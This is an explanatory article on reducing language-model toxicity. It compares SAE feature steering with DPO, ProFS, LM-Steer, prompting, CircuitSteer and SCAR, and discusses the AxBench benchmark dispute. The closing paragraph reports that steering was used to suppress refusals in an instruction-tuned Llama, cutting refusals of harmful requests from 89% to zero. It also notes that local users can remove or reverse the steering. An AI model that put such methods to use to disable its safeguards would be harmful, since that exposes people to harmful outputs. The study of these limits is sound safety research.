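$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \text{sigmoid}\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+)}{p_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{p(y^-)}{p_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability under the model in training, $p_0$ is the probability under the original model, and $\beta$ controls how closely the new model stays to the old one. The loss falls when the clean continuation gains more probability than the toxic one.

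**ProFS** edits the weights directly. It compares the model's activations on toxic and non-toxic text, finds a few directions that separate them, and removes those directions from the output weights of the MLPs:

$$W' = (I - P)\,W$$

Here $P$ projects a vector onto the toxic directions, so an edited MLP's output no longer has any component along them. Goyal and colleagues tried three ranges of layers for each model and kept the best, which started at layer 6 in GPT-2 Small and layer 12 in Gemma.

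**LM-Steer** changes the last step of the computation. A model scores each token $v$ by taking the dot product of its final vector $c$ with the token's output embedding $e_v$. LM-Steer learns a matrix $W$ and scores the token like this instead:

$$c \cdot (e_v + \epsilon W e_v) = (c + \epsilon W^\top c) \cdot e_v$$

The right-hand side is the original scoring rule applied to a shifted final vector. So LM-Steer is also a kind of steering, but its shift depends on the context and comes from labelled data, which were online comments that Jigsaw released for one of its competitions. Detoxify was also trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions, which may give LM-Steer an advantage when Detoxify scores the outputs.

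### Where steering overtakes them

Goyal and colleagues plot the baseline scores without printing the numbers, but on Gemma the scores for DPO and LM-Steer must lie between 0.12 and 0.32. The paper reports that both methods reduced toxicity more than steering with feature 11992, which scored 0.32 at strength 2.5, but less than steering with feature 13324, which scored 0.12. On GPT-2 Small, DPO was the strongest baseline and lowered toxicity by more than feature ablation did (0.14).

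The table covers the features chosen by frequency and adds what the fluency ratings showed for each setting.

| Model | Steering setting | Against the baselines | Readable text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Ablation | Loses to DPO | Yes |
| GPT-2 Small | Constant, 2.0 and 2.5 | Beats all five | No |
| GPT-2 Small | Per-input, high strengths | Beats all five | Mostly |
| GPT-2 Small | Per-token, layer 10 | Loses to DPO | Mostly |
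| Gemma-2-2B | Ablation | Loses to DPO and LM-Steer | Yes |
| Gemma-2-2B | Constant, 1.5 to 2.5 | Beats all five | Yes |
| Gemma-2-2B | Conditional, high strengths | Beats all five | Yes, except per-input at 2.5 in layer 20 |

Steering worked less well with the features chosen by maximum activation. On Gemma, it needed a strength of at least 2.0 to beat every baseline at layer 20, and it stayed behind DPO and LM-Steer at layer 10.

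On GPT-2 Small, per-input steering is the only method that might reduce toxicity more than the alternatives while keeping the text readable. But its average fluency may include many texts that it didn't steer, so the texts it made less toxic may not have stayed readable.

### What "up to 20%" refers to

According to the abstract of *Breaking Bad Tokens*, steering surpasses the baselines "by up to 20%". Goyal and colleagues don't show how they calculated this figure, which could mean two things.

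The 20% figure might be a relative reduction, meaning that the steered score was 20% below the best baseline's score. That doesn't fit GPT-2 Small. If steering lowered its score to 0.02, the best baseline would have scored 0.025, but DPO left GPT-2 Medium at 0.208 in Lee and colleagues' experiment. A relative reduction would fit Gemma alone, with the best baseline scoring about 0.14.

The other possibility is 20 points on a scale of 100, or 0.20 on the toxicity score. If DPO left GPT-2 Small at around 0.2, as it did the larger model, steering that brought toxicity close to zero would beat DPO by almost exactly that much. This reading seems more likely, but it would mean the headline number came from settings where nearly every continuation was incoherent. On Gemma, a gap of 0.20 is possible only if the better of DPO and LM-Steer scored about 0.31, close to the top of its range.

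### Was it a fair contest?

A safety instruction is a weak baseline for a base model because the model continues it like the opening of a document. For example, an instruction not to write offensive material, followed by half an insult, could easily be the start of a web page about content moderation that quotes the full insult.

Saadatinia and colleagues tested a longer instruction that asked for a polite and professional continuation and listed five rules. It lowered toxicity by 0.053 on the base Gemma-2-2B and by 0.110 on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. This difference is consistent with the instruction working mostly on models trained to follow instructions, but the models also differ in size, so instruction tuning may not explain all of it.

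Gemma-2-2B-IT is the obvious model for a fairer test. Goyal and colleagues used steering to reduce its toxicity score from 0.31 to about 0.12, but they compared the result only with the unsteered model. If a one-sentence instruction lowered the score as much, few developers would bother with an SAE.

The methods also got unequal amounts of tuning. Goyal and colleagues ran DPO and LM-Steer with default settings and ProFS with three settings. For constant steering, they had 15 to 40 combinations of feature and strength at each layer, and they reported the best feature. LM-Steer also has an adjustable strength, $\epsilon$, and increasing it might have closed some of the gap.

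They also give no fluency ratings or benchmark scores for the five baselines. So even on Gemma, where the steered text stayed readable, we know which method had the lowest toxicity but not which had the best balance of toxicity and quality. They left out decoding methods, in which a classifier guides the choice of each word. They doubt these because such methods need a lot of data, slow the model down and can make the text less coherent.

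### Steering several layers at once

The comparison that Saadatinia and colleagues published in August 2026 does take fluency into account. CircuitSteer, their multi-layer method, steers with the averaged decoder directions of linked features. It links feature $i$ in one SAE to feature $j$ in the next SAE up if both fire above 1.5 on the same prompt and their directions have a cosine similarity above 0.10. Each link's score is how much more often it appears on toxic prompts:

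$$S(i \rightarrow j) = P(i \rightarrow j \mid \text{toxic}) - P(i \rightarrow j \mid \text{harmless})$$

A link that appears on 40% of toxic prompts and 5% of harmless ones scores 0.35, and CircuitSteer keeps the 30 best.

The similarity requirement is there because pushes at different layers could cancel each other if their directions conflict. The requirement is mild, since a cosine of 0.10 is well above chance in 2,304 dimensions but still means an angle of 84 degrees, which is close to perpendicular.

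The table shows each method's best result for Gemma-2-2B on RealToxicityPrompts within their perplexity limit of 1.5 times the normal level.

| Method | How it steers | Reduction in toxicity | Perplexity compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention | Shifts 20 attention heads chosen with linear probes | 0.119 | 1.12 |
| CircuitSteer | Linked SAE features at four layers | 0.113 | 1.32 |
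| Contrastive vectors, three layers | Mean activation on toxic text minus mean on harmless text | 0.070 | 0.95 |
| Representation engineering | Linear "reading vectors" | 0.070 | 1.00 |
| Prompting | Instruction to be polite | 0.053 | 1.27 |
| SAE-SSV | Vector limited to relevant SAE features, one layer | 0.044 | 0.95 |
| SpARE | SAE features picked by their activations, one layer | 0.031 | 0.96 |
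| Contrastive vector, one layer | As above | 0.022 | 1.02 |
| LoReFT | Small learned edits to the activations | No valid setting | |

Inference-time intervention, which needs no SAE, did slightly better than CircuitSteer on toxicity and perplexity. The difference in toxicity is far too small to be meaningful with 50 toxic prompts. The lower bound of 0.050 that Saadatinia and colleagues give for CircuitSteer's toxicity suggests a standard error of about 0.04, so even the gap between CircuitSteer and the contrastive vectors could be due to chance.

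The stronger argument for CircuitSteer is its reliability. It was the only method with a valid setting in all eight combinations of two models and four tasks, which included toxicity, anger and flattery of the user. Inference-time intervention had no valid setting in three of the eight, including toxicity on Llama.

It's less clear that the linked features cause the reduction in toxicity. When Saadatinia and colleagues dropped the similarity requirement, the reduction on Gemma rose from 0.075 to 0.088. When they kept only features that pointed away from each other, it fell to 0.046. The requirement mattered much more for flattery, where every simplified version of the method failed on Gemma.

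Contrastive vectors applied at the same four layers as CircuitSteer lowered toxicity by up to 0.232, twice as much as CircuitSteer. But they kept perplexity within the limit at only two of the seven strengths, while CircuitSteer did so at all seven. Part of this may be due to scale. A contrastive vector is a difference between two averages, which can be much longer than CircuitSteer's average of unit-length directions, and the same multiplier would then give a much bigger push. Someone willing to tune the strength carefully might prefer the contrastive vectors.

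### What the language model judge found

Perplexity can miss broken text, so Saadatinia and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate toxicity and fluency from 0 to 2. The contrastive vectors reduced toxicity most only where fluency dropped sharply. CircuitSteer's text stayed much more fluent across the range of strengths.

In one example, the prompt was an angry complaint about someone who kept linking to a website. Without steering, Gemma's continuation contained more swearing and scored 2.0 for toxicity and 0.62 for fluency. With CircuitSteer, the continuation was about discrepancies in the public record and homes for families, and it scored 0 for toxicity and 1.20 for fluency. The steered text reads better but no longer follows from the complaint.

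This judge's instructions count profanity as toxic only when it accompanies an attack on someone, while Detoxify tends to flag swearing whatever the intent. The judge compared CircuitSteer only with contrastive vectors, not with inference-time intervention, which was its closest competitor on Gemma.

### The dispute over AxBench

The wider argument about SAE steering began with *AxBench*, which found that simply asking for a concept works far better than amplifying an SAE feature for it. The benchmark gives an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model an ordinary request, and the steering method has to bring a given concept into the answer. A language model rates the answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

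$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

If any of the three is zero, the whole score is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen give an example of a response that still scored well. They amplified a feature for alcohol and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5 out of 2.

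On Gemma-2-2B-IT, prompting scored 0.698 in the layer 10 comparison and 0.731 in the layer 20 comparison, while SAE features scored 0.177 and 0.151. Results were similar on the larger Gemma-2-9B-IT and are shown here with later results from Arad and colleagues.

| Method on Gemma-2-9B-IT | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
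| Contrastive vector | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues argue that *AxBench* used badly chosen features. When they kept only features with a high output score, which measures how much a feature promotes its own words, SAEs came close to LoRA at layer 20. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement over the original result.

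Only part of the total gain comes from the filter. The rerun without the filter already beat the original scores, perhaps because it sampled different instructions or because the judge's ratings vary. That improvement accounts for three-quarters of the total gain at layer 31. Compared with the unfiltered rerun, the filter multiplied performance by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

The filter also drops the concepts whose features score badly from the test, while the scores for prompting and LoRA still cover every concept. If the remaining concepts are easier, prompting and LoRA would also have scored higher on them.

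Jørgensen and Hansen found signs of that. They suspected that many features had the wrong labels, so they relabelled them using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. For instance, they matched a feature to the tag "baseball" if it fired often on posts with that tag and seldom on others. They also chose the best steering strength for each feature. With tags from several of the sites, SAE steering came close to LoRA's score, but prompting also improved and stayed ahead. They think prompting may have improved because the tags are simpler than the old labels.

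Better labels seem to explain part of the recovery. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their original Neuronpedia labels, the scores were about as low as in *AxBench*. The output score helped only modestly. They also couldn't get Llama 3.1 8B to steer well with its public SAEs, so the recovery may be partly specific to Gemma.

In the notes to the lyrics of his rap song *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), Christopher Potts, who helped create *AxBench*, points out that SAEs were supposed to find concepts without supervision, but researchers keep reintroducing labels. The Stack Exchange pipeline does this too. A team that already has labelled examples of a concept could train a small supervised model on them instead of using an SAE.

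### Why AxBench may not predict detoxification

We can learn little about toxicity from the *AxBench* results because the task is so different. A model trained to follow instructions can easily mention baseball when asked. Jørgensen and Hansen call prompting an unfair baseline for this reason, though they accept that it matters for most practical uses. With GPT-2 Small, the comparison is instead unfair to prompting, because the model was never trained to follow instructions.

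*AxBench* also differs in scoring gibberish zero for fluency, and therefore zero overall, while Detoxify can give it an excellent score. The benchmark would have marked GPT-2 Small's near-zero toxicity results as failures. Detoxification studies could easily use the same harmonic mean, replacing the concept rating with a rating for whether the text is free of abuse.

Some direct evidence also suggests that the *AxBench* rankings don't carry over to toxicity reduction. LoReFT came second to prompting in the table for Gemma-2-9B-IT, yet it had no valid setting when Saadatinia and colleagues used it to reduce toxicity in the base Gemma-2-2B. Prompting was far ahead of every other method on *AxBench* but ranked in the middle for toxicity. It did much better on the instruction-tuned Llama, with a reduction of 0.110 against 0.128 for CircuitSteer. General claims for either side are therefore risky.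 A good prompt may well be hard to beat on an instruction-tuned chat model, and nobody has yet tested this with Goyal and colleagues' features.

### Building toxicity into the SAE

Instead of searching a finished SAE for toxic features, a team can reserve one in advance. SCAR, a method from 2024, trains an SAE with toxicity labels. One chosen feature has to predict whether the text is toxic, and the rest learn to reconstruct the activations as usual. The loss has an extra term for this:

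$$\mathcal{L} = \text{reconstruction error} + \text{error of the chosen feature in predicting the label}$$

The developer then turns that one feature up or down while the model generates text, without having to search through thousands of features or read unreliable explanations of them. The method should also reduce feature splitting, because training pushes everything labelled toxic towards a single feature.

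This method can't use an existing public SAE, because each model and each new definition of toxicity needs its own. The feature also picks up any bias in the labels, and even a feature that matches the labels well may still not give a good steering direction.

Sparse representation steering, a 2025 method tested on Gemma-2-2B-IT, keeps the public SAE and uses supervision to choose which features to edit. It runs pairs of prompts that call for opposite behaviours, compares the distribution of each feature's activations between the two sets, and edits the features that differ most. It targeted safety, fairness and truthfulness, so its results don't show how well it would reduce swearing. Saadatinia and colleagues group it with the single-layer SAE methods, which did worse than their own method on Gemma, but they didn't test it.

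### Data, running cost and inspection

The methods differ most in what a developer must have before starting.

| Method | Toxicity data | Preparation | Extra work for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | None | A longer prompt to read |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | Pairs of continuations | Training the model | None |
| ProFS | Pairs of texts | One edit to the weights | None |
| LM-Steer | Labelled comments | Training one matrix | Very little |
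| Constant SAE steering | A list of words | A trained SAE and a person to check features | One vector subtraction |
| Conditional SAE steering | A list of words | The same | A check for each toxic feature as well |
| CircuitSteer | Toxic and harmless prompts | SAEs at several layers | One vector addition per steered layer |
| SCAR | Labelled text | Training a new SAE | Running part of the SAE |

Constant steering adds almost no computation once the vector exists. In Gemma-2-2B it takes 2,304 subtractions per token, while the model itself does roughly 5 billion operations. CircuitSteer needs little more computation. Saadatinia and colleagues took about 38 seconds on one GPU to find the features from 500 examples, and generation doesn't use the SAEs after that.

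In *Methodological disaster zone*, Potts estimates that reproducing Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs, would take about 175,000 hours on AI chips and cost $210,000 to $350,000, excluding the cost of running Gemma or storing its activations. He argues that training thousands or even millions of tiny supervised models takes fewer resources in many respects than training one large SAE. But the estimate averages less than $900 per SAE, and anyone can download the Gemma Scope SAEs for free. His argument is strongest for models without public SAEs, because a contrastive vector needs only two sets of prompts and a few minutes.

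Goyal and colleagues count inspection as an advantage of SAEs over retraining methods such as DPO, although a feature's label can be far from its use, as with feature 21237, the one for words starting with "prof". Developers can also inspect the directions that ProFS and contrastive vectors produce by listing the tokens each direction promotes. SAEs also let them see the texts on which a feature fires and split a mixed direction into parts.

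Goyal and colleagues also hope that steering will be harder to get around than fine-tuning, which people can undo with clever prompts or a little more training, but they didn't test it against such attacks. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the subtraction out or reverse it. Steering can also make a model less safe. When Saadatinia and colleagues used CircuitSteer to suppress refusals in the instruction-tuned Llama, the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 89% to zero.
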